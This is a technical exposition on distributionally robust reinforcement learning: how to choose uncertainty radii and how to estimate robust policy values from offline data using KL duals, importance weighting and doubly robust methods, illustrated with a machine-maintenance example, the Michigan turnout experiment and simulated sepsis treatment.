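An owner with records from several halls can measure how far each one is from the old hall and choose a radius that covers most of these distances. Suppose there are 19 other halls and the new hall is one more draw from the same population. Each of the 20 is then equally likely to be the farthest from the old hall, so a radius equal to the largest of the 19 distances has a 95% chance of covering the new hall. With only four other halls, the chance falls to 80%.

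Sampling error makes halls look more different than they are. If two halls are identical and the owner has 100 transitions per state from each, the observed repair frequencies still differ by 0.056 on average. With 10,000 transitions, the average difference is 0.0056. More data per hall can therefore reduce the estimated radius, but only towards the value given by the true differences between halls.

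Blanchet and colleagues tried this approach on data from an experiment on turnout in Michigan's August 2006 primary, with 180,002 voters in 101 cities. The experimenters randomly assigned each household to receive either no letter or one of four letters. The mildest letter appealed to civic duty, and the strongest showed the household's and its neighbours' voting records. Choosing which letter to send, if any, is a one-time decision, so the radius limits how far the joint distribution of voters' characteristics and responses may shift. The reward was 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that ranged from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest letter.

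They held out each city in turn and learned policies from the other 100. To estimate a radius, they split the training cities at random into groups of 20% and 80%, estimated the KL divergence of the smaller group from the larger, and repeated this 100 times. The estimate compared both the voters' characteristics and their probability of voting given those characteristics. They first had to merge birth years and household sizes into a few classes, because a birth year that appears only in the smaller group makes the divergence infinite. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

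That figure may well be too low for the task. It measures the distance between two large pools of cities, but each policy was tested on a single city. Pooling averages out much of what makes a city unusual. Because KL divergence is convex, a pooled group is never farther from the rest than its cities are on average.

The policies were small decision trees. Each received one score per held-out city, estimated by importance sampling:

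| Policy | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| Robust, radius 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

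The robust policies did better than the ordinary policy in the bad cities and had similar mean scores. The ordinary policy's mean was 0.039, and the robust policy at radius 0.1 had a slightly higher mean. The ordinary policy scored −0.284 in its worst city, which was lower than the robust policies' worst scores.

Some of this improvement may come from the measurement, though. At a radius of 0.4, the paper's example tree sends nothing to almost everyone, because that action has the least variable reward. Five times as many voters had received nothing as had received any one letter, so the score of a policy that sends nothing is less noisy. In a city of average size, the standard deviation of the score from chance alone is roughly 0.015 for that policy and 0.034 for one that always sends a letter. Less noise narrows the spread of scores and raises the low percentiles even if the policy is no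 better.

### The cost-of-robustness curve

The second approach needs no other environments. Blanchet and colleagues plot the optimal robust value against the radius. They treat the drop from the value at radius zero as what is given up for protection against shifts, and choose the largest radius that keeps this drop within a stated limit.

Suppose the owner can hire a backup machine for a standing fee of 0.1 a day. It produces 0.5 on days when the main machine is broken, so the daily reward becomes 0.9 when the main machine works and 0.4 when it doesn't. Starting from the working state, the robust values at a total variation radius of $\rho$ (up to 0.5) are

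$$8.59 - 14.06\,\rho \;\text{ without the backup}, \qquad 8.30 - 7.03\,\rho \;\text{ with it}.$$

The optimal robust value is the higher of the two policies' robust values. With a budget of 1, the owner can accept a robust value as low as 7.59, which the policy with the backup reaches at a radius of 0.1. If the new hall is identical to the old one, the owner loses only 0.30, the difference between the two policies' nominal values. This loss is smaller than the budget because the budget also includes a loss that occurs only in the worst case.

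The radius used to evaluate a fixed policy does not affect how that policy performs when the environment stays the same. The machine without the backup earns 8.59 in an unchanged hall at every radius, and the curve shows only how the guarantee weakens as the radius grows.

A budget gives no evidence about the new hall, yet two owners with the same machine and different budgets would get different radii for the same move. The rule also gives the smallest radius where the curve is steepest, so the owner with the most fragile options guards against the smallest shift.

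In the Michigan data, the curve hardly limits the choice of radius. The ordinary value of the learned policies was almost the same for every training radius from 0 to 0.4, while their robust value at a radius of 0.2 rose until the training radius reached about 0.2 and then levelled off. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that, in a coordination game, training with a positive radius lowered the average return in the unchanged environment from 0.366 to between about 0.33 and 0.35. It improved performance under a large shift, but raising the radius beyond a moderate level added little.

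Researchers disagree on how much a wrong training radius matters. In simulations by Blanchet and colleagues, a policy trained at a KL radius of 0.2 had a higher robust value than the ordinary policy at every test radius from 0.02 to 0.4, although the margins were small (0.216 against 0.214 at 0.02, and 0.065 against 0.060 at 0.4). *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that robust training had an advantage only when the real perturbation matched the chosen radius. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), robust cancer-treatment policies beat the ordinary one at every test radius (46.6 months against 39.1 at a radius of 0.25), but the best training radius grew with the shift in the test. In evaluation, a wrong radius always matters because the reported value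 changes directly with the radius.

### Threshold radii

A third use of the curve starts from the return at which the owner's decision would change. For a threshold $y$, the threshold radius is

$$\rho^*(y) = \inf\{\rho \ge 0 : V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob},\rho}(s) \le y\}.$$

Suppose the owner could rent out the machine for 0.75 a day instead of moving it, which is worth 7.5. The robust value of moving it without the backup falls to 7.5 at a total variation radius of

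$$\frac{8.59375 - 7.5}{14.0625} = 0.078.$$

Moving is therefore at least as good as renting unless the daily probability that the machine keeps working, or that it is repaired, changes by more than 7.8 percentage points. The owner only has to judge whether a change that large is plausible, rather than estimate how different the new hall will be. Beyond 0.078, the machine could still earn more than 7.5, but it is no longer guaranteed to earn at least that much.

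The rival can also be another policy whose value depends on the hall. The robust value without the backup falls below the robust value with it at a radius of 0.042. In this example, the policy without the backup is better in every hall within that radius, because the two policies have the same worst-case kernel and the backup pays off only if the main machine has fewer than 8 discounted working days. In general, two policies can have different worst-case kernels, and then comparing their robust values doesn't show which would earn more in a particular environment.

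Threshold radii can be compared only when they are measured with the same distance. With chi-square divergence, the machine's value reaches 7.5 at a radius of 0.049, but this does not mean the machine is more fragile.

Namkoong and colleagues define the same idea for a random total cost $R$ with distribution $P$. Their stability measure is the smallest KL shift that raises the expected cost to $y$:

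$$I_y = \inf_Q\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y\} = \sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\{\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\}.$$

The worst distribution is again an exponential tilt, but here the analyst fixes the expected cost and solves for the radius. Since $R$ is the cost of a whole trajectory, $I_y$ measures a shift in the distribution over whole trajectories and isn't comparable to a radius for single transitions.

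They compared three ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A policy learned by a neural network had the lowest average cost, 1,869, against 1,904 for a simple priority rule and 2,337 for first come, first served. With a threshold of 3,721, about twice the learned policy's average, the stability values were 0.225 for the learned policy, 0.236 for the priority rule and 0.108 for first come, first served. The priority rule's lead is small at this threshold and grows at higher ones. In five simulated changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals or a gradual slowdown in service, the priority rule also held up better than the learned policy.

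Estimation is harder at high thresholds because it depends on rare, very large costs. For exponentially distributed costs, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ up to a threshold of twice the mean. At a threshold of four times the mean, it shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times the data. Discounted returns with rewards between 0 and 1 are bounded, so they avoid this slower rate.

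One can judge whether a threshold radius is large by comparing it with distances between real environments. Spini (2021) does this in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* for a 2008 Oregon lottery that gave low-income adults the option to enrol in public health insurance. The option cut the share of people with out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points. Spini finds that the mix of recipients would have to shift by a KL divergence of 0.327 before this effect disappeared. The calculation assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics respond in the same way everywhere, so it covers only changes in who the recipients are.

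In census data, the eligible population of Texas is at a distance of 0.184 from the experiment, California's is at 0.360 and Vermont's is at 1.61. Twenty-four states are closer than the threshold of 0.327. But the census doesn't measure health status, which the experiment's data included. If health adds 20% to each distance, 19 states are still within the threshold, and if it doubles each distance, only Oregon, Washington and Colorado are. The threshold also has a standard error of 0.102. Spini recommends relying on a lower confidence bound, since an overestimate would overstate robustness. The 95% one-sided bound is about 0.16, and only the same three states are within it, even with no allowance for health.

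### Where a single radius falls short

Distances between past environments are a good guide only if the next one differs in similar ways. The Michigan cities all took part in the same primary election in the same state, so their differences contain little information about a presidential election or a state with different voting rules. The 95% figure for the 19 halls likewise fails if, for example, the owner is moving the machine outdoors, and nothing in the records would reveal this.

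A single radius for every state is rarely realistic. Suppose the other halls differ from the old one by up to 0.1 in the probability of continuing to work, but by only 0.02 in the probability of repair. A common radius must be 0.1 to cover both differences, which gives a robust value of 7.19, while separate radii give 7.47. Estimating separate radii requires enough transitions from each state in each past environment, and few datasets have them once there are hundreds of states.

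*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) avoids choosing a radius by building the uncertainty set from mixtures of several plausible kernels. The set grows as these kernels differ more. If the owner used the kernels of past halls, each probability would have its own range. But a mixture can't give a probability outside the range of the kernels it combines, so the set would leave out a hall dustier than any on record.

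Increasing the radius to cover every shift that might be a concern soon makes the bound of little use. At a total variation radius of 0.5, the machine's robust value from the broken state is 0, a lower bound that holds for any policy whenever rewards are non-negative.

### Restricting the shift with a causal graph

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by limiting which parts of the environment may change. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. A domain expert marks the variables whose behaviour may differ between environments. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) likewise measures how sensitive statistical estimates are to shifts in particular variables.

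In a decision process, this divides the next state into a part $s'_1$ that may behave differently and a part $s'_2$ that follows its old rule once $s'_1$ is known. With $P_0$ as the nominal kernel, the set contains every kernel of the form

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \nu(s'_1 \mid s,a)\,P_0(s'_2 \mid s,a,s'_1),$$

where $\nu$ is within the radius of the nominal distribution of $s'_1$. The ratio of new to old probability then depends only on $s'_1$, so for a divergence based on this ratio, the whole next state has shifted exactly as far as $s'_1$ has. The restricted set therefore lies inside the unrestricted set of the same radius, and its robust value is at least as high.

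They tested this on two simulated tasks. The set is larger when the adversary must keep a smaller fraction of outcomes. In the first task, an agent moves at random on a 6 × 6 grid beside a cliff and sometimes slips towards it. The state also includes a random number unrelated to the agent's movement, and only the slipping can change. In the second task, a learned policy treats simulated sepsis patients and receives a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. Here, only the behaviour of glucose levels can change.

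| Task | Fraction kept | Ordinary value | Robust value, unrestricted | Robust value, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.8 | −1,136 | −1,222 | −1,191 |
| Cliff | 0.4 | −1,136 | −1,448 | −1,416 |
| Sepsis | 0.8 | −0.037 | −0.939 | −0.662 |

On the cliff task, the restriction removes about 37% of the drop in value for the smaller set but only 10% for the larger one. For sepsis, the unrestricted value is close to the worst possible score, and the restricted value is still a very pessimistic bound. Ignoring discounting, they correspond to death rates of about 97% and 83%, compared with 52% for the ordinary value.

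The restriction raises the bound in these results, as it must by construction. The table contains no values from changed environments, so it can't be used to judge how close the bound is to what the policies would earn after a real shift. Singh and colleagues compared estimates with values after a shift for one-time decisions, using synthetic data, and found that the restricted estimate was more accurate for moderate shifts and the unrestricted one for large shifts.

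The method also depends on the graph being right. The general result assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones. The real septic shock records don't include the source of infection, which could easily violate this assumption. And if a component that the expert marked as fixed changes, the deployment kernel is outside the restricted set, however large the radius.

### When the real shift exceeds the radius

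The robust value alone does not guarantee a minimum return under a kernel outside the uncertainty set, but if the set is defined by total variation distance, one can calculate how far below the robust value the return could fall.

Suppose the radius is $\rho$ and the real next-state distributions differ from the nominal ones by up to $d > \rho$. Moving from a nominal distribution towards the real one and stopping at distance $\rho$ gives a distribution inside the set, with at most $d - \rho$ still to go. That remaining step lowers the expected robust value of the next state by at most $d - \rho$ times the range of robust values. The loss can recur at every step, so under the real kernel $P$

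$$V^{\pi,P}(s) \ge V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}(s) - \frac{\gamma\,(d-\rho)}{1-\gamma}\left(\max_{x} V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}(x) - \min_{x} V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)\right).$$

If an owner relies on a guaranteed value of 7.5 at a radius of 0.078 and the actual shift is 0.1, the guarantee falls by 0.31 to 7.19. The owner would need to know $d$ to use this bound in advance.

Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that a larger shift can push the return below the robust value, but say the ordinary optimal policy would then do much worse. This is often plausible but not always true. Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise, while policy B returns 5.55 with probability 0.95 and 3.55 otherwise. A is the ordinary choice, with a nominal value of 5.50 against 5.45. At a KL radius of 0.05, B is the robust choice, with a worst-case value of 5.29 against 5.10. But if the real shift can be as large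 as 0.5, B has the lower worst-case value, 4.8 against 5.0.

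## Estimating a robust value for a single decision

After choosing a radius, the owner still has to estimate the robust value from records. This is easiest for a single decision, because there are no later states to value and so no need for the recursion used in the multi-step case. The literature models a single decision as a contextual bandit, in which the decision-maker observes a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $y$, and the action doesn't affect later contexts. Choosing a letter for each voter in the Michigan data was one such problem.

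Let $Y(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ would earn. Each record contains this reward only for the action taken. The policy under evaluation takes action $\pi(x)$ in context $x$. The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution of contexts and rewards within KL divergence $\rho$ of the nominal distribution, which produced the data. Both the mix of contexts and the way rewards depend on context and action can therefore change.

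### Why the worst case need not appear in the records

The owner has no data from the worst-case environment, but the KL dual form doesn't need any:

$$V_{\mathrm{rob}} = \sup_{\eta>0}\left\{-\eta\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\eta}\big] - \eta\rho\right\}.$$

The expectation is under the nominal distribution, and a KL worst case only reweights the outcomes that are already possible there.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the KL radius is 0.0444. The best dual variable is $\eta = 1.233$. Then $e^{-1/\eta} = 0.444$, the expectation is $0.9 \times 0.444 + 0.1 = 0.5$, and the robust value is

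$$-1.233\ln 0.5 - 1.233 \times 0.0444 = 0.855 - 0.055 = 0.8.$$

The worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of each reward $y$ by $e^{-y/\eta}/0.5$. This raises the probability of a reward of 0 from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the probability of a reward of 1 from 0.9 to 0.8.

Wasserstein sets are harder to handle. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the worst case can move a record to another context, where the policy may take an action whose reward was not observed. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023) use Wasserstein sets in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* because KL sets exclude outcomes outside the nominal support, but they note that Wasserstein sets generally require more computation.

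### The weighted estimator

The expectation in the dual form is over the evaluated policy's actions, but the records contain the actions of the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this difference with importance sampling. The normalised form of its estimator works as follows.

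1. Give record $i$ the weight $w_i = 1/\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)$ if $a_i = \pi(x_i)$, and zero otherwise.
2. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights. For any $\eta$, the estimated expectation is then
$$\hat W(\eta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-y_i/\eta}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$
3. Form the empirical dual, $\hat\varphi(\eta) = -\eta\ln\hat W(\eta) - \eta\rho$.
4. Maximise it over $\eta > 0$. The maximum is the estimated robust value.

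To apply this to the machine, treat one day as a single decision. The policy is to service a working machine, and the reward is 1 if it still works the next day. Suppose the operator serviced it with probability 0.2 on dry days and 0.8 on humid ones, and the owner has 400 records:

| Weather and action | Days | Still working | Broken | Weight per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, serviced | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5 |
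| Humid, serviced | 160 | 136 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Either, not serviced | 200 | not used | not used | 0 |

The machine kept working on 87% of the serviced days, but that figure overweights humid days, which were half of all days and 80% of the serviced ones. With each dry day weighted by 5 and each humid day by 1.25, the working days count for $38 \times 5 + 136 \times 1.25 = 360$ out of 400, or 0.9. The empirical dual is therefore the one just solved, and the estimate is 0.8. Without the weights, it would have been 0.76.

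The empirical dual is concave in $\eta$, so Newton's method suits it well. Each step reweights the records in proportion to $w_i e^{-y_i/\eta}$ and computes the mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ of the rewards under these new weights. The slope of the dual is $D - \rho$, where $D = -\ln\hat W(\eta) - m/\eta$ is the KL divergence between the new weights and the original normalised ones. The update is

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \frac{\eta^3}{s^2}\,(D-\rho),$$

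and it stops changing when the divergence equals the radius. Starting from $\eta = 1$, the machine example gives 1.163, 1.226 and 1.233. The dual is already 0.797 at the starting point, so an imprecise $\eta$ does little harm. A poor start can still make the method fail. From $\eta = 3$, the first step leads to $-5.9$, which is not a permitted value. For small radii, the square root of the reward variance divided by $2\rho$ is a sensible starting point, here about 1.

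The final weights also describe the worst case, in which the share of humid days rises from 50% to 53%. The probability that the machine keeps working falls from 0.95 to 0.89 on dry days and from 0.85 to 0.72 on humid ones. If the owner knew that the new hall had the same weather, this uncertainty set would be larger than necessary. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) develops an estimator for that situation, in which only the distribution of rewards given the context can shift.

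### Why the weights must be normalised

The weights have an expected average of 1, but their average $S$ in a particular sample will differ. Without the second step, the empirical dual behaves like $\eta\,(-\ln S - \rho)$ at large $\eta$. If $S$ is below $e^{-\rho}$, the dual grows without limit as $\eta$ increases, and the estimated robust value is infinite. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) reports such infinite estimates in practice and proves when they occur.

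The threshold for the machine is 0.957. The average weight falls below it in more than a quarter of samples with 400 days of records, but in about 0.1% of samples with 10,000 days. Normalised weights always average 1, so the estimate that uses them cannot exceed the largest possible reward.

Omitting the normalisation causes more trouble in a search for the best policy. Si and colleagues found that without it, the search favoured policies whose actions matched the records as little as possible, because few matches make $\hat W$ small and the estimated value high.

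### What the data must satisfy

The analysis assumes independent records and a known behaviour policy. It also needs four conditions.

The first is no hidden confounding. Given the context, the recorded action must be independent of the rewards that the different actions would have earned. This allows the serviced days to stand in for the days without service. The condition would fail if the operator serviced the machine whenever it rattled and the records did not mention the rattling. Serviced days would then be unusually bad, and no amount of data would correct the estimate. A hidden factor is harmless if it affects the reward but not the recorded action. Its frequency may differ in the new environment, as long as the resulting shift stays within the radius.

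The behaviour policy must also take every action with at least some minimum probability in every context, which caps the weights. If the operator serviced the machine on only 1% of dry days, each of those service days would have a weight of 100, and a few records would dominate the estimate. When evaluating a single policy, the minimum is needed only for the actions that policy takes.

Rewards must lie between 0 and some bound $M$. The best $\eta$ is then at most $M/\rho$, which gives the search an upper limit.

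The last condition rules out rewards that are possible but extremely rare. If rewards are continuous, their density in every context must stay above a positive constant from 0 to $M$. If they are discrete, each possible reward must have at least some minimum probability in every context. Suppose a serviced machine failed with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1. The robust value at a radius of 0.0444 would be 0.979, but about 82% of samples of 400 days would contain no failure on a serviced day, and the estimate from those samples would be 1 at any radius. A minimum probability ensures that a large enough sample contains every outcome that the worst case makes more common. Blanchet and colleagues note that without such a condition the error can shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ for some related divergences.

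### How accurate the estimate is

Under these conditions, Blanchet and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the normalised estimator. If the best dual variable $\eta^*$ is positive, then for $n$ records

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(\hat V_{\mathrm{rob}} - V_{\mathrm{rob}}\big) \Rightarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{(\eta^*)^2}{W^2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\big(e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\eta^*} - W\big)^2}{\pi_b(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right], \qquad W = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\eta^*}\big].$$

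The error is thus approximately normal in large samples. Dividing by $\pi_b$ makes the estimate noisier when the behaviour policy rarely took the evaluated policy's actions. Estimating $\eta^*$ does not add to the large-sample variance, because the dual is flat at its maximum.

In the machine example, $\sigma$ is 0.62. With 400 records, the standard error is 0.031, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86. The ordinary value of 0.9, estimated with the same weights, has a standard error of 0.023. The robust value is harder to estimate because it depends more on the breakdowns, which are rare. The interval accounts only for sampling error and does not cover a shift beyond the radius.

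If the radius is so large that $\eta^*$ is zero, the robust value is the lowest possible reward, and the error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

Si and colleagues tested the estimator in a simulation with four actions and contexts made up of ten random numbers. The behaviour policy chose each action with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the context. The evaluated policy was a fixed decision tree, and the KL radius was 0.2. For comparison, they also computed a benchmark that used the rewards of all four actions, which only a simulation can supply. The table gives averages and standard errors from 100 repetitions:

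| Estimator | 1,000 records | 10,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised weights | 0.0256 ± 0.0207 | 0.0255 ± 0.0066 | 0.0245 ± 0.0021 |
| Unnormalised weights | 0.0294 ± 0.0312 | 0.0258 ± 0.0101 | 0.0247 ± 0.0030 |
| All rewards observed | 0.0267 ± 0.0099 | 0.0254 ± 0.0034 | 0.0247 ± 0.0010 |

All three estimates approach the same value, and ten times the data reduces the standard errors by a factor of about three, as the theorem predicts. Seeing only one reward per record roughly doubles the standard error, so matching the benchmark takes about four times as many records. Normalising the weights roughly halves the number of records needed, but at 1,000 records the standard error of the normalised estimate is still almost as large as the robust value.

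As the radius increased from 0 to 0.8 in a single run with 100,000 records, the normalised estimate fell from 0.247 to −0.172 and stayed within 0.003 of the benchmark throughout. The estimator worked here even though the simulated rewards were normally distributed and therefore unbounded, which violates one of its formal conditions. The benchmark came from the same nominal environment, so these tests check how accurately the robust value is estimated, not whether the radius is well chosen.

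### Putting the weight inside the exponential

A superficially similar estimator comes from Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. Written for rewards instead of costs, and without the cap they place on large weights, it is

$$\sup_{\eta>0}\left\{-\eta\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-w_i y_i/\eta}\right) - \eta\rho\right\}.$$

Here the weight multiplies the reward inside the exponential. Weighting the reward is correct for an ordinary average, because $w_iy_i$ has the same expectation as the policy's reward, but it is not correct inside the exponential, which is not linear. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $e^{-w_iy_i/\eta}$ converges to a value at least as large as the correct expectation. With a fixed radius, the estimator therefore converges to a number that is at most the robust value and usually below it.

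For the machine, the limit is 0.52 instead of 0.8. The calculation counts the 200 days without service as rewards of 0, although the machine may have worked well on those days. The adversary can therefore lower the average by making such days more common. Si and colleagues describe this as perturbing the behaviour policy as well as the environment. But how often the operator used to skip the service does not affect the reward from daily service in the new hall. If the operator had always serviced the machine, all weights would be 1 and both estimators would give 0.8.

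Faury and colleagues instead wanted a performance guarantee for an unchanged environment and used a radius proportional to $1/n$. As the radius shrinks, their robust estimate approaches the ordinary weighted estimate with a margin for its sampling error. That error depends on which actions the behaviour policy happened to take, so it makes sense for the distribution of actions to vary too. The formula fails only when one keeps the radius fixed to represent a real shift.

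### How this differs from doubly robust estimation

"Doubly robust" estimation protects against errors in fitted models, not against a change of environment. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to contextual bandits. The method fits a model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ of the expected reward and corrects its predictions with the weighted records:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat\mu(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + w_i\big(y_i - \hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

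The estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the weights are correct. When the reward model is correct, its prediction errors average zero, so wrong weights add no bias. When the weights are correct, the second term cancels the reward model's error on average. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the estimate is also accurate when one of the two is good but not perfect.

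If both models are correct, the doubly robust estimate for the machine converges to 0.9, its value in the old hall, as the number of records grows. If the probability of staying in work is 0.8 in the new hall, the estimate is too high by 0.1. The weighted KL estimator allows for such a shift, but it depends on a correct model of how the operator chose when to service the machine. If the owner wrongly believed that the operator ignored the weather, the estimator would weight all serviced days equally and give a robust value of 0.76 instead of 0.8.

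The second weakness matters because the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is often unknown. The Michigan experimenters chose the probabilities of their letters, but nobody knows the probabilities behind doctors' decisions. An analyst then has to estimate $\pi_b$, and a flexible model of it may converge slowly, which can make the weighted estimator converge slowly too.

Kallus and colleagues combine the two kinds of protection. The KL dual requires a prediction of $e^{-Y/\eta}$, which is a different regression for every $\eta$, so they first use the weighted estimator to find a rough value of $\eta$. At that value, they fit one model for $e^{-Y/\eta}$ and another for $Y e^{-Y/\eta}$, alongside a model of the behaviour policy. They then correct the predictions with the weighted records, as in ordinary doubly robust estimation, and solve for $\eta$ and the robust value together. They use separate parts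 of the data for fitting and evaluation.

The errors of the fitted models affect the estimate mainly through their product. The estimate can therefore have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ even if the error of each model shrinks only slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$. It also has the smallest possible large-sample variance, which the weighted estimator generally does not reach even when the behaviour policy is known. The reduction in variance depends on how well the context predicts the reward. In the machine example with 400 records, the standard error would fall only from 0.0311 to 0.0307, because the weather explains little of the variation.

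In their simulations with five actions and radii from 0.1 to 0.3, the combined estimator had a lower mean squared error than the weighted one once the sample was large enough. With at least 10,000 records and an estimated behaviour policy, it was competitive with methods that used the true probabilities. It could be less stable than the weighted estimator when the sample was small, the radius large and the behaviour policy unknown.

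All of these estimators rely on records whose action exactly matches the policy's. For a continuous action such as a price, an exact match almost never occurs. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) extends the weighted estimator to this case by also counting records with nearby actions. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the doubly robust estimator. If $h$ is the width of the window around the policy's price, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nh}$. A narrower window reduces the bias from mismatched prices but leaves fewer records to average.

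## Estimating a robust value in a finite Markov decision process

Whereas a single decision requires one worst-case expectation, a Markov decision process requires one for each state. Each expectation depends on the values of other states, which the analyst must estimate from the same data. When there are finitely many states, the simplest approach is to extend the plug-in estimate from the nominal value to the robust value.

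### The plug-in estimate

For a given policy $\pi$ and a state-action rectangular set, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the observed frequencies $\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$, where $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of the $N(s,a)$ recorded visits that led to $s'$.
2. Put a set of fixed radius $\rho$ around each row of frequencies.
3. Start from $V_0 = 0$ and repeat
$$V_{t+1}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q:\,D(q,\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \rho}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')V_t(s')\right]$$
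until the values stop changing.

The dual forms reduce the minimum in the last step to a search over one number. Panaganti and Kalathil use the same procedure for total variation, chi-square and KL sets, but they take the maximum over actions instead of the policy's average because they are looking for the best policy.

Suppose the owner has 100 transitions from each of the machine's states. The machine kept working in 88 of the transitions from the working state and was repaired in 53 of those from the broken state. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case probabilities of these outcomes are 0.78 and 0.43. The estimated robust value from the working state is then 7.11, compared with a true robust value of 7.19.

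The frequencies are unbiased estimates of the nominal probabilities, but the worst-case expectation is generally not linear in them. For the $\phi$-divergences it is convex in the centre of the set, so by Jensen's inequality a worst-case expectation computed from frequencies is on average at least as high as the true one. The plug-in estimate therefore tends to be too high when data are scarce.

### From one-step error to the error in the value

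Let $T$ be the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation under the nominal kernel and $\hat T$ the same operation with the frequencies in its place. Write $V$ for the true robust value and $\hat V$ for the estimate, so $V = TV$ and $\hat V = \hat T\hat V$. Then

$$\hat V - V = \big(\hat T\hat V - \hat TV\big) + \big(\hat TV - TV\big).$$

If $d$ is the largest difference between $\hat V$ and $V$ in any state, the first bracket is at most $\gamma d$, because $\hat T$ is a contraction. The second bracket is the one-step error. It measures how far one update goes wrong when it starts from the correct values. If its largest size is $e$, then $d \le \gamma d + e$, and therefore

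$$d \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, the one-step errors are −0.028 for the working machine and 0.042 for the broken one. The bound allows a total error of 0.42, but the actual total is 0.08, partly because the one-step errors have opposite signs.

Yang and colleagues bound the error for every policy at once, so they need a version of this inequality that takes the largest one-step error over all possible value functions. Evaluating a single policy chosen without looking at the data is considerably easier, because it requires only the one-step error at that policy's true robust value, which is a fixed set of numbers.

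For total variation, a short calculation is enough. The dual form contains expectations of capped values. Such an expectation is the lowest value plus the area under the curve that gives, for each level up to the cap, the probability of a next state worth more than that level. If the observed curve is never off by more than $u$, the expectation is off by at most $uR$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest robust values. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds $u$. With $n$ transitions from each of $S$ states and a policy that does not randomise, the error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

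$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2S/\delta)}{2n}}$$

in all states at once. For the machine with 10,000 transitions per state and 95% confidence, this is 0.21. The number of states appears only inside the logarithm.

### KL sets and the exponential constant

For KL sets, Zhou and colleagues proved in 2021 that one can estimate the robust value of a given policy from historical data with a finite-sample error bound, and that a policy learned from $n$ records falls short of the best one by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The rate is the usual one, but the constant is huge. According to Yang and colleagues, the required sample size includes a factor

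$$C = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula. If $\beta$ were 1, the factor would be about 22,000 at a discount factor of 0.9 and more than $10^{43}$ at 0.99. Panaganti and Kalathil stated the exponential dependence openly in their own KL bound but did not remove it.

The exponential factor comes from the logarithm in the KL dual form, which depends on the data through $\ln Z_\eta$, where $Z_\eta$ is the average of $e^{-V/\eta}$ over next states. Values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $Z_\eta$ can be as small as $e^{-1/(\eta(1-\gamma))}$. Taking the logarithm roughly divides a small absolute error in $Z_\eta$ by $Z_\eta$, which can multiply the error by as much as $e^{1/(\eta(1-\gamma))}$.

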